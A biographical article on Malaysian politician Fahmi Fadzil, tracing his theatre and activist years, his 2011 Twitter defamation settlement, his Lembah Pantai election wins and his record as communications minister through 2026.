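# Fahmi Fadzil: from theatre and activism to Malaysia's Minister of Communications

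## Education, theatre and street protest, 1981 to 2010

Fahmi Fadzil (born 4 February 1981) is a Malaysian politician of Parti Keadilan Rakyat (PKR, the People's Justice Party). He has been communications minister since December 2022. He is also the member of parliament for Lembah Pantai in Kuala Lumpur and the government spokesperson, who reports Cabinet decisions to the press. He still held these posts on 4 December 2026, when The Star's *Loke still on leave, says Fahmi* (2026) and Free Malaysia Today's *Loke still on leave, unsure when he resumes duties, says Fahmi* (2026) reported his answers to journalists about a colleague's leave.

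Fahmi trained as a chemical engineer, left the profession within months and worked for several years as an actor and writer before joining PKR in 2010. Most of his acting and writing was political, and it began with the upheaval that also produced the party.

### Reformasi

The United Malays National Organisation (UMNO), which relies on the ethnic Malay majority for support, led every Malaysian government from independence in 1957 until 2018. It governed in coalition, in later years as head of Barisan Nasional (the National Front). Mahathir Mohamad was prime minister from 1981 to 2003, and for much of the 1990s his deputy, Anwar Ibrahim, looked like his successor. Mahathir dismissed Anwar in September 1998. Anwar drew large crowds to rallies against the government, and police arrested him later that month. Courts convicted him of corruption in 1999 and of sodomy in 2000. His supporters regarded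 both cases as political. In September 2004 the Federal Court, the country's highest, allowed his final appeal in the sodomy case because it found a key prosecution witness unreliable (Amnesty International, 2005).

The protest movement that began with the dismissal took the name Reformasi (reform). In April 1999 Anwar's wife, Wan Azizah Wan Ismail, founded the National Justice Party to contest elections on the movement's behalf, and in August 2003 it merged with the older Malaysian People's Party to form PKR. The National Justice Party had won five seats in parliament in 1999, and PKR won one in 2004. In March 2008 PKR won 31 seats, and together with its allies it deprived Barisan Nasional of the two-thirds majority needed to amend the constitution.

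Fahmi's family had ties to both sides. His mother's parents were UMNO stalwarts, he said in an interview for Shah's *Dreaming about different Malaysias* (2010), and his grandfather helped to set up the party's organisation in either Petaling Jaya or Selangor (Fahmi was unsure which). His parents had been at the University of Malaya when Anwar was a student there. By 1998 both were civil servants, his mother a staunch supporter of Anwar and his father of Mahathir, and the family avoided politics at home, as he recalled in Iskandar's *PKR's Fahmi Fadzil* (2017). His father later changed sides. On election day in 2008 he wanted to ride around town on his motorbike with an opposition flag, and Fahmi had to tell him that campaigning was over. Fahmi distinguished his grandparents' UMNO from its successor, telling Shah that the old party had died in 1987, the year a leadership contest split it.

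He was a 17-year-old schoolboy when he went to hear Anwar speak at the National Mosque in 1998. His explanations vary a little. He told Iskandar that he had no interest in politics then and wanted to know why people were going out to be beaten and arrested. He told the Malay Mail (2016) that Reformasi was his political coming of age, and connected it with how little Malaysians could find out at the time about how their government worked. In the 1999 election he hung posters in Lembah Pantai for Zainur Zakaria, a lawyer standing for the new party, who lost to UMNO's Shahrizat Abdul Jalil. In 2004 and 2008 he volunteered for another candidate, Sivarasa Rasiah, and on the night of the 2008 vote he read out the results to the crowd at Sivarasa's operations centre.

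### Article 19, Purdue and a short career in engineering

After school Fahmi went to the private Taylor's College, where he met Mark Teh, the director with whom he would do much of his stage work. Teh recalled in McKay's *Questioning Mark* that his literature lecturer, Mohan Ambikaipaker, made students watch and review plays and encouraged them to attend demonstrations. A student theatre group grew out of this circle, called Article 19 after the article on freedom of expression in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

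The group performed weekly in classrooms for about twenty minutes. Teh set out its three rules in Iwaki's *Five Arts Centre* (2016): the script had to be original, the piece had to address a current social issue, and each performance had to use the space in a new way. Students at public universities risked expulsion for political activity, but Teh said he did not need to worry about this at a private college. Marion D'Cruz, a choreographer and co-founder of the Five Arts Centre collective, saw one of the performances and offered her support. In the Japan Foundation's *Marion D'Cruz*, she described the arrangement as an exchange in which the students got rehearsal space and helped with front-of-house work. The group later took the name Akshen.

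Most of its members then left for universities abroad. Fahmi flew to the United States in 2001 to continue his studies, at Purdue University in Indiana. He was in the country on 11 September, and told Iskandar that he joined demonstrations against the war in Afghanistan that year and against the Iraq war in 2003. By September 2003 he had his degree: The Star's *Who’s who in ADA APA?* introduced him as a 22-year-old graduate in chemical engineering who had acted with Akshen and in the play *Atomic Jaya*. (Teh, speaking to Iwaki many years later, gave his subject as sociology, which is a slip.)

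He worked as an engineer for two or three months, in the research and development department of a Japanese company. He felt stifled in the factory and found that the job had little to do with what he had studied. He told Iskandar that he had only wanted a break, which he spent helping friends who taught theatre to children.

### The arrests at police headquarters

On 28 February 2004, within months of his return, police arrested Fahmi outside Bukit Aman, the national police headquarters in Kuala Lumpur. The fullest account is the one he gave Iskandar almost fourteen years later. He had gone to film activists delivering a memorandum against deaths in custody. Police first seized a graphic artist, Fahmi Reza, over a banner they considered provocative. The crowd tried to calm things down, but officers ordered it to disperse and then brought out the water cannon. Fahmi Fadzil was recording the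 arrest of Tian Chua, a vice-president of Anwar's party, when police took him as well. He remembered that 34 people were detained in all and released after about eight hours.

Journalists and human rights groups at the time counted seventeen arrests, half that number. Malaysiakini's *Police use water cannon to disperse police abuse demo, 17 arrested* reported that police held thirteen men and four women for illegal assembly and released them on bail by six in the evening. Six days after the protest, two international federations named all seventeen, including Fahmi Fadzil, in an open letter to the prime minister, OMCT's *Malaysia* (2004). His detention is therefore well documented, and the hours roughly match his memory, but the figure of 34 is almost certainly a mistake. Neither document mentions his filming, so the reason he gives for his arrest rests on his word.

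The police and their critics disagreed about who had caused the trouble. Kuala Lumpur's police chief, Mustafa Abdullah, said that he had been ready to receive three representatives, that the group wanted to bring in at least seven, and that the crowd then sat down and refused to move. Amnesty International said that police fired water laced with a chemical irritant without sufficient warning. Business Recorder reported no injuries, but OMCT listed bruises on two of the detainees and a neck injury on a third. Fahmi told Iskandar that in the United States, by comparison, he had seen respect for the freedom to assemble.

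### Five Arts Centre and Taman Medan

Akshen's members had meanwhile joined Five Arts Centre itself. Five artists founded this collective in 1984 to make work from Malaysian stories and local conditions, when many artists in the region were looking for their own forms after colonial rule. According to BASKL's *Five Arts Centre maps out a new future*, it has no artistic director and its members share the responsibility. June Tan, a member, said in Higuchi's *An Artist Collective that Acutely Intervenes in the Contemporary Sociopolitical Reality* that anyone may propose anything, even a swimming pool, but must be prepared to argue about it for three hours with 14 people, who at that time included a lawyer and someone from corporate finance. When Higuchi remarked that Fahmi's move into politics had come as a surprise, Teh replied that it had surprised the collective too.

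The Taman Medan Community Arts Project took the collective's younger members out of the theatre and into Taman Medan, an area on the southwestern side of Kuala Lumpur where ethnic violence killed six people in March 2001. Philip (2012), in *Community Theatre in The Absence of Community*, described the area as socially and economically marginalised, with a transient population and an unstable idea of community. Teh and a group of filmmakers and visual artists ran workshops for local children aged ten to sixteen and worked in the corridors of the blocks of flats, hoping to get the children to address racial prejudice. In the early phases, participants would not cooperate, community leaders were reluctant, and the organisers dropped their openly political aims, according to Zedeck Siew's 2006 article *Facilitator, Chill Thyself!*, from My Art Memory Project. The project nevertheless won a prize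 for community work in 2004 at the Boh Cameronian Arts Awards, a Malaysian award scheme for the performing arts.

Some biographical summaries date Fahmi's part in this project to 2012, which is a decade too late. The Star mentioned the project in 2003, and Iwaki, who interviewed Teh, dated its workshops from 2002 to 2005. Siew's figure of three and a half years by December 2005 also points to a start in mid-2002. The wrong date may come from Philip's article, which appeared in 2012. The dates of Fahmi's own involvement are less clear. According to a profile in R.AGE, The Star's youth section, he was actively involved in 2002, but he was a student at Purdue until 2003, and Teh told McKay that he began the work after the rest of Akshen had left the country. Fahmi probably did most of his work on the project after he came home.

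### Shadow puppets

Around 2004, Fahmi became absorbed in *wayang kulit*, the shadow theatre in which a puppet master, the *dalang*, moves leather figures behind a lit cloth screen and voices all of them. The main form in Malaysia belongs to the northeastern state of Kelantan and tells a local version of the Hindu epic Ramayana. In My Art Memory Project's May 2007 interview *Shadow Runners*, Fahmi attributed the attraction partly to an engineer's interest in symbols and systems. He also said that he had not "yet" trained as a dalang.

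Fahmi and his friends set up Projek Wayang, a long experiment in what shadow theatre might mean in Kuala Lumpur, where most of the audience knew films better than puppets. At least a dozen people took part, trying out versions with cardboard and with bare hands. They held their first public evening in December 2006 with the musicians Azmyl Yunor and Aziz Ali. Fahmi liked the form's rude humour for political reasons too. He told R.AGE that folk art could disrupt the balance of power because it let performers make fun of kings, princes and themselves.

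The project led to *Dua, Tiga Dalang Berlari* ("Two, Three Puppet Masters Running"), which Teh directed in 2007 after about five months of rehearsal. Its makers dropped the working title, *Operasi Dalang*, because they wanted the show to be cheeky and the name sounded too much like Operasi Lalang, the mass arrests of 1987.

Half of the piece was documentary. It followed two real masters from Kelantan, Hamzah Awang Amat and Abdullah Ibrahim, better known as Dollah Baju Merah, who started out at about the same time. Officials wanted Dollah to tour abroad, but his father would not let his only son go, so Dollah suggested Hamzah. Hamzah travelled the world, became a National Artist and wrote a curriculum for teaching the form, which lowered his standing among other puppeteers. Dollah stayed in Kelantan, gave his heroes mobile phones and was hugely popular. The background to both lives was the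 ban that the Islamic party PAS imposed when it took power in Kelantan in 1990. The state relaxed it in about 2005, on condition that performers cut the pagan elements.

Fahmi, Wong Tay Sy and Lim Chung Wei played all the parts, using yellow, red and blue plastic ponchos as puppets. They also waved the ponchos like flags. A reviewer for the arts website Kakiseni, whose review is now on My Art Memory Project, took this as a reference to the nationalism that had threatened shadow play. Fahmi Reza, the artist from the Bukit Aman protest, moved scraps of paper on an overhead projector until they formed Kelantan's coat of arms. The other half of the show retold the tale of Betara Kala, a man-eating monster who chases his prey into a shadow play and stays to watch. The dalang has to keep him entertained, and the audience learns how shadow play works as the monster asks about the screen, the lamp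 and the banana stem that holds the puppets.

The reviewer called it "a damn good show", largely because the performers did not take themselves too seriously, and thought that Fahmi captured the silliness of the form best of the three. The reviewer also thought the piece showed that boredom was a greater danger to shadow theatre than religious disapproval, since a cinema offers a bigger screen. The company had planned to take the show to students for little or no money, but a cast member caught chickenpox, which disrupted the dates, and the tour never reached the public universities.

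Fahmi himself claimed more for the puppet tradition. Malaysia's constitution makes being a Muslim part of the definition of a Malay, and in the 2000s politicians argued hotly over what being Malay and Muslim required. The puppet plays told Hindu stories, but their Malay practitioners explained the art's spiritual meaning in Islamic terms. For Fahmi this was a reminder that "another kind of Malay / Muslim is possible", and he contrasted it with the "keris-waving nonsense" of the day, when UMNO's youth leader had brandished the keris, a Malay dagger, at party assemblies. A puppet tradition cannot settle what Islam permits, and PAS had treated the same mixture as a reason for a ban. But the example supports Fahmi's point by showing that Malay Muslims had lived with such mixtures for generations.

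### From the stage to an interview programme

Fahmi won the most promising artist prize at the Boh Cameronian awards, in 2006 according to Iskandar and the New Straits Times (2022) and in 2007 according to Shah. The 2007 date is better supported, because Shah specifies the fifth annual awards and the *Shadow Runners* interview of May 2007 calls the prize recent. The jury may have been judging productions from the previous year, which would explain the discrepancy. In 2006 Fahmi also reached a wider audience by co-starring in the television drama series *Gol & Gincu* ("Goalposts and Lipstick").

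Fahmi took part in a young artists' programme at the Kunstenfestivaldesarts, a Brussels festival, and its director came to Kuala Lumpur in 2008 to see him perform. He continued to work on stage after entering politics, as one of four performers in *Baling*, Teh's documentary play about the failed 1955 peace talks between Malaya's leaders and the Communist guerrillas. The play toured internationally from 2015.

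After the 2008 election Fahmi, Teh and the sound designer Hardesh Singh saw that Malaysia had hardly any online interview programmes, and started one. The Fairly Current Show aired every Thursday on the internet channel PopTeeVee, with Fahmi as host. He put short questions to a wide range of people, including fishermen affected by the dispute with Singapore over the island of Pulau Batu Puteh, a former British high commissioner and the activist Marina Mahathir. In July 2010 he interviewed Woon King Chai, one of four Universiti Kebangsaan Malaysia students whom police had arrested. He then interviewed Hilman Idham, a student activist, about why anyone would risk expulsion for politics. The news site The Nut Graph carried both episodes.

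Nurul Izzah Anwar, Anwar's daughter, was another guest that year. She had won Lembah Pantai from Shahrizat in 2008. Lopez's *The quiet rise and rise of Fahmi Fadzil* dates their first meeting to this interview, although Fahmi had already volunteered in her constituency on nomination day in 2008. He told the Malay Mail that she was of his generation and, unlike many opposition figures, had not come from UMNO. After the recording, she asked him to help with some activities in Bangsar, a neighbourhood in her constituency, and he joined her party by the end of the year.

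## From party aide to member of parliament, 2010 to 2022

### Working for Nurul Izzah Anwar

Fahmi joined PKR in 2010 as Nurul Izzah's political secretary and, according to Iskandar, became information chief of its Lembah Pantai branch the same year. He had already volunteered in campaigns in the constituency in 1999 and around Petaling Jaya in 2004 and 2008. He and Nurul Izzah worked on food stamps and education programmes for poorer residents.

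Nurul Izzah told the Malay Mail in March 2018 that Fahmi had been her political secretary since 2008. By his own account he started in 2010, and she was perhaps counting from the day he turned up to help at her first nomination. His departure date is less clear. Some accounts say he left in 2013, when he became the party's communications director, but the Malay Mail wrote in February 2016 that he had stopped two years earlier, which suggests 2014. He may have done both jobs for some months.

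In the 2013 election he helped her defend the seat against Raja Nong Chik Raja Zainal Abidin, an UMNO minister. She won by 1,847 votes, or three percentage points. Political work paid badly. The Malay Mail reported that by 2016, friends of his in banking and engineering were earning up to eight times as much as he was.

### One hundred apologies

Fahmi first made international news over a tweet of 25 January 2011, in which he said a friend's wife had resigned from Female magazine because it was giving her "so much shit because she's pregnant". Within hours he apologised there to the magazine and its publisher, Blu Inc Media. Nathaniel Tan (2011), a columnist who had known him since school, reproduced both messages.

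The publisher's lawyers sent a letter demanding unspecified damages and a second apology in major newspapers, according to Yoong's (2011) Associated Press report, *Malaysia defamation case*. Fahmi could not afford newspaper notices, according to an AFP report in Dawn, so the two sides settled on 100 apologies on Twitter over three days. His lawyer, Syahredzan Johan, would not say who had suggested this. AFP dated the agreement to March, while Yoong dated it to the week the apologies began.

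Fahmi posted the first apology on Thursday 2 June. It began "I've DEFAMED Blu Inc Media & Female Magazine" and said that his tweets about their personnel policies were untrue. He told AFP that he would post one about every 35 minutes and finish at 6.45 on Saturday evening. At that rate, posting all 100 would take him through both nights. He had about 4,200 followers at the start, and Legal Current's *Bizarre settlement has Malaysian man tweet apology 100 times* reported a significant increase by the end.

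Some outlets wrote that a court had ordered the apologies. The Next Web's *Malaysian man ordered to tweet an apology 100 times in defamation case* (2011) made this claim, then added a correction that the parties had settled out of court. Fahmi may have contributed to the mistake by telling AFP that under the settlement he had "been ordered" to tweet. Neither agency mentioned a hearing, and both described a lawyers' letter and a private agreement, so reports that the company had sued him were probably wrong too.

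It is unclear whether the original complaint was true. Fahmi retracted it under threat of a claim he could not have paid, so the retraction is weak evidence that it was false. Yoong could not reach the company for comment. Tan said he did not know, and urged Blu Inc to publish its own account of what happened to the employee.

The case set off an argument about defamation law. A contributor to the legal blog LoyarBurok, writing as Jac, pointed out that Fahmi could have fared much worse. Criminal defamation carried up to two years in prison, and she could find no limit on civil damages. In 2000 the Federal Court had ordered a freelance journalist and two others to pay the businessman Vincent Tan RM7 million. The United Nations expert on freedom of expression was urging governments to abolish the criminal offence because they and others were using defamation law to silence critics online. By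 comparison, Jac thought an apology was a fair and inventive way to settle.

She objected to the number of apologies. She guessed that the publisher wanted repetition because a tweet soon drops out of sight. But the original tweet had disappeared just as quickly, she argued, so the company would have struggled to prove damage, and 100 apologies looked like a punishment. This goes a little too far, since other users can copy a tweet, and even one seen only briefly can do harm. She was also optimistic to think that such a settlement would not frighten people into silence. Syahredzan expected the case to make Malaysians more aware of the consequences of what they wrote, and over the previous year the authorities had arrested or charged several people for Facebook posts about royalty or religion.

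Commentators agreed more readily that the publisher had hurt itself. Users mocked its magazines and called for boycotts. Emily Tan (2011) suggested in *Social media judgement backfires on Malaysian publisher Blu Inc* that the settlement might be more trouble than it was worth. Nathaniel Tan compared the company to a Mercedes that had hit a small motorbike and looked bad no matter who was at fault. The 100 apologies also spread the allegation to readers around the world who would never have seen the first tweet.

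Another online defamation case ended more conventionally that August. An electronics company had sued Charles Hector, a lawyer and blogger who defended migrant workers. After more than six months, he agreed to pay one ringgit in damages and one in costs, and to publish a half-page apology in two daily newspapers, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Malaysian migrant workers' advocate pressured to accept settlement with electronics company* (2011). Fahmi had been unable to afford newspaper space for his apology.

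### Communications director, and the views of 2016

Fahmi became PKR's communications director in September 2013 and held the post for almost nine years. He sent the party's statements to journalists by WhatsApp and often hosted events for Pakatan Harapan, the coalition PKR formed with its allies in 2015. He also wrote a column for The Star. By early 2016 he was vice-chief of PKR's youth wing and ran the party's service centre in Setiawangsa, a Kuala Lumpur seat the party hoped to win. By the end of 2017 he was also a deputy secretary-general.

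When Fahmi gave the February 2016 interview to the Malay Mail, Malaysians could vote only from the age of 21, and only if they had registered. In it, he complained that people in Kuala Lumpur had to register at the Election Commission's office, while village heads in neighbouring Selangor could still sign people up. His party wanted the state to register everyone automatically. He also wanted the voting age lowered to 18, because Malaysians of that age could join the police or the army and die for a country whose government they had no say in choosing.

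Both changes became law. Parliament passed the constitutional amendment in July 2019, with votes from government and opposition, and it took effect in December 2021. The Malaysian Insight reported that there were 21.2 million eligible voters by the November 2022 election, 5.8 million of them newly added, and attributed the increase to the lower voting age. Automatic registration must have mattered more, at least in Lembah Pantai, because the roll there grew by 27% between 2018 and 2022 and voters aged 18 to 20 made up only 4% of it.

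His other main cause was freedom of information, and he used Kuala Lumpur City Hall as his example. The federal government appoints the city's mayor, and residents do not elect a council. Fahmi estimated that City Hall's budget was almost as large as those of the Penang and Selangor state governments combined. The opposition held most of the city's parliamentary seats but had only one representative on City Hall's advisory board, who came from Selangor.

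Selangor and Penang already had their own information laws, but a federal law has taken much longer. Thevananthan (2025), who published a database of election results since 1955 in *The Malaysian Election Corpus (MECo)*, observed that the lack of a federal law has held back even basic research on elections. The government, with Fahmi by then in the Cabinet, tabled a bill on 13 July 2026, according to The Star's *Freedom of Information Bill tabled for first reading in Parliament* (2026). The Malaysian Bar, the lawyers' body, criticised the bill in *Freedom of Information Bill* (2026) as far below international standards and too concerned with the procedure for requesting documents. In September, Mahavera (2026), in *Getting the Freedom of Information law Malaysia deserves*, reported doubts that the government could deliver the law at parliament's next sitting. Later that month, while the bill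 was still a proposal, the minister Azalina Othman Said conceded that there was no point in passing it if it became a means of controlling information, as Alhadjri (2026) reported in *Azalina*.

### The 2018 election

Nurul Izzah said in March 2018 that if she had to pick a successor in Lembah Pantai, it would be Fahmi. When PKR announced him as a candidate, it did not yet say where he would stand, according to Malaysiakini's *After speculation, PKR’s Fahmi announced as GE14 candidate*. Nurul Izzah eventually moved to Permatang Pauh, a safer seat in Penang, and Fahmi took her place. Some people thought the party was sending him out as a sacrificial lamb, according to The Star TV's *Fahmi Fadzil* (2018).

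The constituency runs from the well-off neighbourhood of Bangsar to blocks of public housing in Kerinchi and Pantai Dalam. Slightly more than half of the voters were Malay, and most of the others were Chinese or Indian, according to Lopez. Raja Nong Chik, who was standing again for UMNO, had kept visiting since he lost in 2013, and some residents said they saw more of him than of Nurul Izzah. When he criticised her record, Fahmi answered in the Malay Mail that opposition members received no federal money for their constituencies. He said she had gone without about RM50 million over ten years, at an average of RM5 million a year, and that with that money she too could have painted the public flats.

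On election night, 9 May, Raja Nong Chik led by 3,000 votes at 7 pm, but Fahmi was 5,000 ahead at 8:30, according to The Star's *PKR's Fahmi Fadzil emerges victorious after a neck-and-neck battle* (2018). Fahmi won by 5,598 votes. In his victory remarks, reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Rest today, for we start work tomorrow, says Fahmi* (2018), he promised to look after members of UMNO and PAS as well.

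His majority was three times Nurul Izzah's in 2013, although his share of the vote was about one percentage point lower than hers. Much of this was because PAS, PKR's ally in 2013, now ran its own candidate. That candidate took 8% of the vote, while UMNO's share fell by more than six points.

### In government and out of it

Pakatan Harapan won the 2018 election under Mahathir, who had left UMNO and made peace with Anwar. Fahmi entered parliament as a government backbencher. In August he warned that Malay politics could become more radical and exclusive by the next election, according to Malaysiakini's *MP warns of Malay politics becoming more ‘exclusivist’ by GE15* (2018).

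Much of his work was local. Developers had renamed part of Kampung Kerinchi Bangsar South, a smarter name that some residents felt was erasing the area's identity. Fahmi had promised to restore the old name and did so in January 2019, according to Newswav's *POLITICALLY FRANK*. That December he presented a list of ten achievements from his first year. Malay Mail's *Fahmi Fadzil is first MP to present his ‘report card’* (2019) reported that no MP had done this before. According to a summary by Aliran, a Malaysian reform group, the list included the Kerinchi name, a food bank with cheap fresh fish, free English lessons, a free bus service and help for 2,400 homeowners in Taman Seri Sentosa who lacked individual titles to their flats. The list was his own assessment, and some items, such as the bus, also depended on other authorities.

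On 10 February 2020 he discussed City Hall, local elections and the state of the government in BFM's *Lembah Pantai, The Dichotomy Of Kuala Lumpur* (2020). The government collapsed two weeks later. Mahathir resigned, and his party left the coalition, as did a group of PKR members of parliament led by Azmin Ali, PKR's deputy president. On 1 March Muhyiddin Yassin became prime minister with the support of UMNO and PAS. Fahmi stayed with PKR and so moved into opposition. He sat on the select committee on rights and gender equality. In March 2021 the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute (2021), a research centre in Singapore, invited him to discuss the future of Reformasi and its parties out of power.

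Muhyiddin was prime minister until August 2021. His successor, Ismail Sabri Yaakob of UMNO, was the third prime minister to take office since the 2018 election, as Lee and Hutchinson noted in *GE2022 IN PERSPECTIVE*. Ismail Sabri had only a thin majority, and in September he signed a memorandum with Pakatan Harapan that promised reforms in exchange for political stability. The memorandum led to equal constituency funding for government and opposition members, which removed the disadvantage Fahmi had complained of in 2018. It also led to a law against party-hopping, under which members who defect, as Azmin's group had done, lose their seats. Fahmi warned members who were thinking of stalling this bill that voters might reject them, and parliament passed it in July 2022.

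By that autumn he said the government had kept about 83% of the memorandum's promises, according to Aliran's *Election 2022* (2022), a profile by Lopez, a declared supporter. Lopez counted voting at 18 among the memorandum's achievements, but Parliament had passed that reform two years before the memorandum existed, so the agreement can at most have helped bring it into force.

Fahmi apparently became chief of PKR's Lembah Pantai division in 2022, since Bernama's *FAHMI RETAINS LEMBAH PANTAI DIVISION CHIEF POST UNCONTESTED* (2025) describes the term that began in 2025 as his second in a row. He also ran for one of the party's four elected vice-presidencies in 2022 and lost (The Vibes, 2022). Anwar appointed him information chief three days after the party's July congress (Bernama, 2022). In September, he became communications director for the whole coalition.

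### The 2022 election

Fahmi defended his seat in Lembah Pantai on 19 November 2022. He had spent the pandemic taking aid to its poorer neighbourhoods, but still met stubborn loyalty to Barisan Nasional there, according to Malaysiakini's *In Lembah Pantai, Fahmi tackles some unwavering BN resistance*. Residents who spoke to The Vibes (2022) mostly found him helpful. A burger stall owner had no complaint about Fahmi himself but suspected his assistants of playing favourites in choosing which requests to pass on to him.

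He won by 13,912 votes, a figure that the New Straits Times (2022) marked as official on the night.

| | 2018 votes | 2018 share | 2022 votes | 2022 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fahmi Fadzil (PKR) | 33,313 | 50.24% | 35,359 | 46.09% |
| UMNO | 27,715 | 41.80% | 21,447 | 27.96% |
| PAS | 5,277 | 7.96% | 19,098 | 24.90% |
| Fourth candidate | – | – | 810 | 1.06% |
| Valid votes | 66,305 | | 76,714 | |
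| Fahmi's majority | 5,598 | | 13,912 | |

The fourth candidate, Noor Asmah Mohd Razalli, stood for a new alliance under Mahathir and lost her deposit.

Fahmi's majority over the runner-up grew by 8,314 votes, although his share of the vote fell by four points. Three-quarters of the increase came about because UMNO, the runner-up both times, lost 6,268 votes. Fahmi gained the other 2,046, too few to keep pace with an electorate that had grown from 80,346 to 101,828, while PAS gained 13,821.

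In 2018 UMNO and PAS together polled 32,992 votes, 321 fewer than Fahmi, so he would have won even if every PAS voter had switched to UMNO. In 2022 they polled 40,545, which was 5,186 more than he did. He may therefore have owed his second victory to a divided opposition, and might have lost to a single opponent.

The figures do not show this, because a party that withdraws cannot make all its voters support another party. If PAS had stayed out in 2022 and the other votes had remained the same, UMNO would have had to make up a deficit of 13,912 votes from 19,098 PAS supporters. About 73% of them would have had to vote for UMNO if none had chosen Fahmi, or 83% if one in ten had. If UMNO had stayed out instead, PAS would have needed about 76% of UMNO's voters, assuming none chose Fahmi.

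Transfers on that scale are possible, but ballots do not record second choices, and UMNO supporters had reasons not to switch to PAS, whose coalition, Perikatan Nasional, campaigned against both UMNO and Pakatan Harapan. Some might have preferred Fahmi to PAS, and others might have stayed at home. Nationally, the election produced a hung parliament, and UMNO's leaders chose to govern with Pakatan Harapan. Anwar became prime minister on 24 November and brought Fahmi into his Cabinet in December.

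## Running the communications ministry, 2022 to 2026

Fahmi took office as Minister of Communications and Digital on 3 December 2022. Bernama's *Fahmi Fadzil Helms Digital Communications Ministry* (2022) listed him among 14 newcomers to the Cabinet and reported that journalists already relied on him to confirm stories about PKR and its coalition. In Malaysiakini's *If I change as a person, please tell me, says Fahmi*, he promised "no fancy watches" and said he hoped to usher in a digital golden age by improving infrastructure, securing data and attracting investment. He added that the government did not intend to curb free speech but would not tolerate disinformation, defamation or hate speech.

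The job put him in charge of the MCMC, which licenses telecommunications companies and acts on online content. He also oversaw the state broadcaster RTM and the national news agency Bernama, the source of many press reports of his speeches. The minister makes some regulatory decisions personally. For example, Fahmi chose the date the Online Safety Act came into force, according to Skrine's *Subsidiary Legislation and Frequently Asked Questions issued for the Online Safety Act* (2026).

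### From one 5G network to two

Malaysia had a single wholesale 5G network when Fahmi became minister. One company, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB), built it and sold capacity to the mobile operators, which sold it on to the public. In May 2023 Fahmi announced that a second network could go ahead once DNB covered 80% of populated areas. In November 2024 the Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) chose the operator U Mobile to build it.

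A second network means paying for more masts and equipment, but it ends the country's dependence on one company. Mahpar (2026) reported in *Govt to maintain dual 5G network policy, says Fahmi* that Fahmi's main argument in November 2026 was that each network could back up the other. DNB uses equipment from the Swedish company Ericsson, while U Mobile uses the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE, so a fault in one supplier's technology should not bring down both. However, the backup was not yet in place three and a half years after Fahmi announced the policy. He had only asked the operators to discuss how customers would switch in an emergency.

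He was prouder that Malaysia had set its policy independently. He told a conference in Qatar that month that the single network had gone against the advice of GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association. He was the minister who steered the move to two networks. According to Astro Awani's *MWC Doha* (2026), he warned against "technological colonialism", in which countries with more advanced technology tell others what they may do. He also wanted the industry to make better use of 5G before moving on to 6G. He put Malaysia's 5G coverage at about 92% and take-up at 89%.

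### The Good Vibes Festival

On 21 July 2023, the first night of the three-day Good Vibes Festival in Sepang, Matty Healy of the British band The 1975 condemned Malaysia's anti-LGBT laws on stage and kissed his bandmate Ross MacDonald. Fahmi's ministry ordered the festival to close immediately and said it would not compromise with anyone who challenged or ridiculed Malaysian law.

The order also stopped performers who had done nothing wrong, and ticket holders lost the remaining two days. It also fit poorly with Fahmi's past, since he had once admired shadow theatre for letting performers mock kings. An answer he gave at a mosque later that month, to a question about the festival, led to a separate dispute and to lawsuits.

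### The division of December 2023

Anwar split the ministry on 12 December 2023. Fahmi kept telecommunications, postal services, broadcasting, the media and the creative industry, the remit listed in GSMA's *Datuk Fahmi Fadzil*. He also kept the MCMC, RTM, Bernama and the film agency FINAS. Gobind Singh Deo, communications minister from 2018 to 2020, took charge of the new Digital Ministry, which received the agency that promotes the digital economy, the national cybersecurity agency and the department that enforces personal data law.

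The Digital Ministry leads on AI policy, and the National AI Office opened under it in December 2024. Fahmi is responsible for AI-generated material published online, because the MCMC regulates online content. The two portfolios overlap. When Fahmi tells social media companies to check their users' ages, for example, the Digital Ministry oversees the law protecting the data they collect.

Much of the work Fahmi kept was unrelated to regulating speech. In May 2026 he announced that RTM and Unifi TV would show all 104 football World Cup matches. In October he launched free postal delivery of medicines to more than 80,000 patients in remote or poor areas, with a budget of about RM5 million.

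### Licences for platforms

In July 2024 the MCMC announced that any social media or messaging service with at least eight million users in Malaysia, roughly a quarter of the population, would need a licence from 1 January 2025. Fahmi justified the requirement by saying that more than 90% of the complaints the MCMC received concerned harms such as scams, child sexual abuse material, illegal drug sales and hate speech.

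An industry group whose members included Google and Meta asked the government to pause the plan, and Fahmi refused. Critics also worried about free speech, since a government that licenses a platform can pressure it over lawful criticism. Fahmi's figure does not address this concern, because it describes what the public reports to the MCMC and does not limit what the MCMC may ask a platform to remove.

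At first, platforms had to apply for a licence. From 1 January 2026, Fahmi used section 46A, a new provision of the Communications and Multimedia Act, to treat every service above the threshold as licensed, whether or not it had applied. *Online safety in Malaysia* (2026), by the law firm Rahmat Lim, explains the change and adds that a lower threshold would probably bring in X (formerly Twitter), which suggests that X was still too small to need a licence.

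### The amendments of December 2024

Parliament passed a wider set of amendments to the same Act in December 2024. The most disputed change was to section 233, which makes some online speech a crime. The section had covered "offensive" content posted with intent to annoy. The amendments replaced "offensive" with "grossly offensive", added explanations of the terms and raised the maximum fine from RM50,000 to RM500,000.

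Fahmi, who had once posted 100 apologies to settle a defamation claim, said that the changes would give Malaysians more freedom of speech because they clarified provisions that were too broad. He also said that parody and satire would not be crimes. The narrower wording supports his claim, but people still have to guess what an official will find grossly offensive, and they can now be fined ten times as much if they guess wrong. Someone who is unsure whether a joke is legal may be more cautious than before.

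### The Media Council and the press freedom ranking

Fahmi's policy towards journalists relied more on self-regulation. In February 2024 he launched a code of ethics to replace one about 35 years old. It told journalists, among other things, to be fair, to protect their sources and to keep personal interests out of their reporting. A year later, after media companies had cut more than 100 jobs and some had paid salaries late, he called in about 30 media representatives to discuss how their companies treated staff.

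On 26 February 2025 the lower house passed the Malaysian Media Council Bill. The law set up a council through which the media industry would regulate itself, with guaranteed places for women and for members from East Malaysia. Supporters had wanted such a council since 1973. Fahmi called the vote a significant victory for media freedom. The council elected its officials in November 2025.

A media council can hear complaints and set standards, but it cannot repeal the criminal laws that journalists fear. Fahmi implicitly accepted this in January 2026, when he said he would meet the council to look for ways to tackle repressive laws affecting the media.

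Reporters Without Borders, an international press freedom group, ranked Malaysia 107th in its 2024 index, 34 places lower than the year before. Fahmi called the result unsatisfactory, but pointed out that the country had been 119th in 2021 under Muhyiddin and 113th in 2022 under Ismail Sabri. He also said no journalist had been arrested or taken to court since Anwar's government took over.

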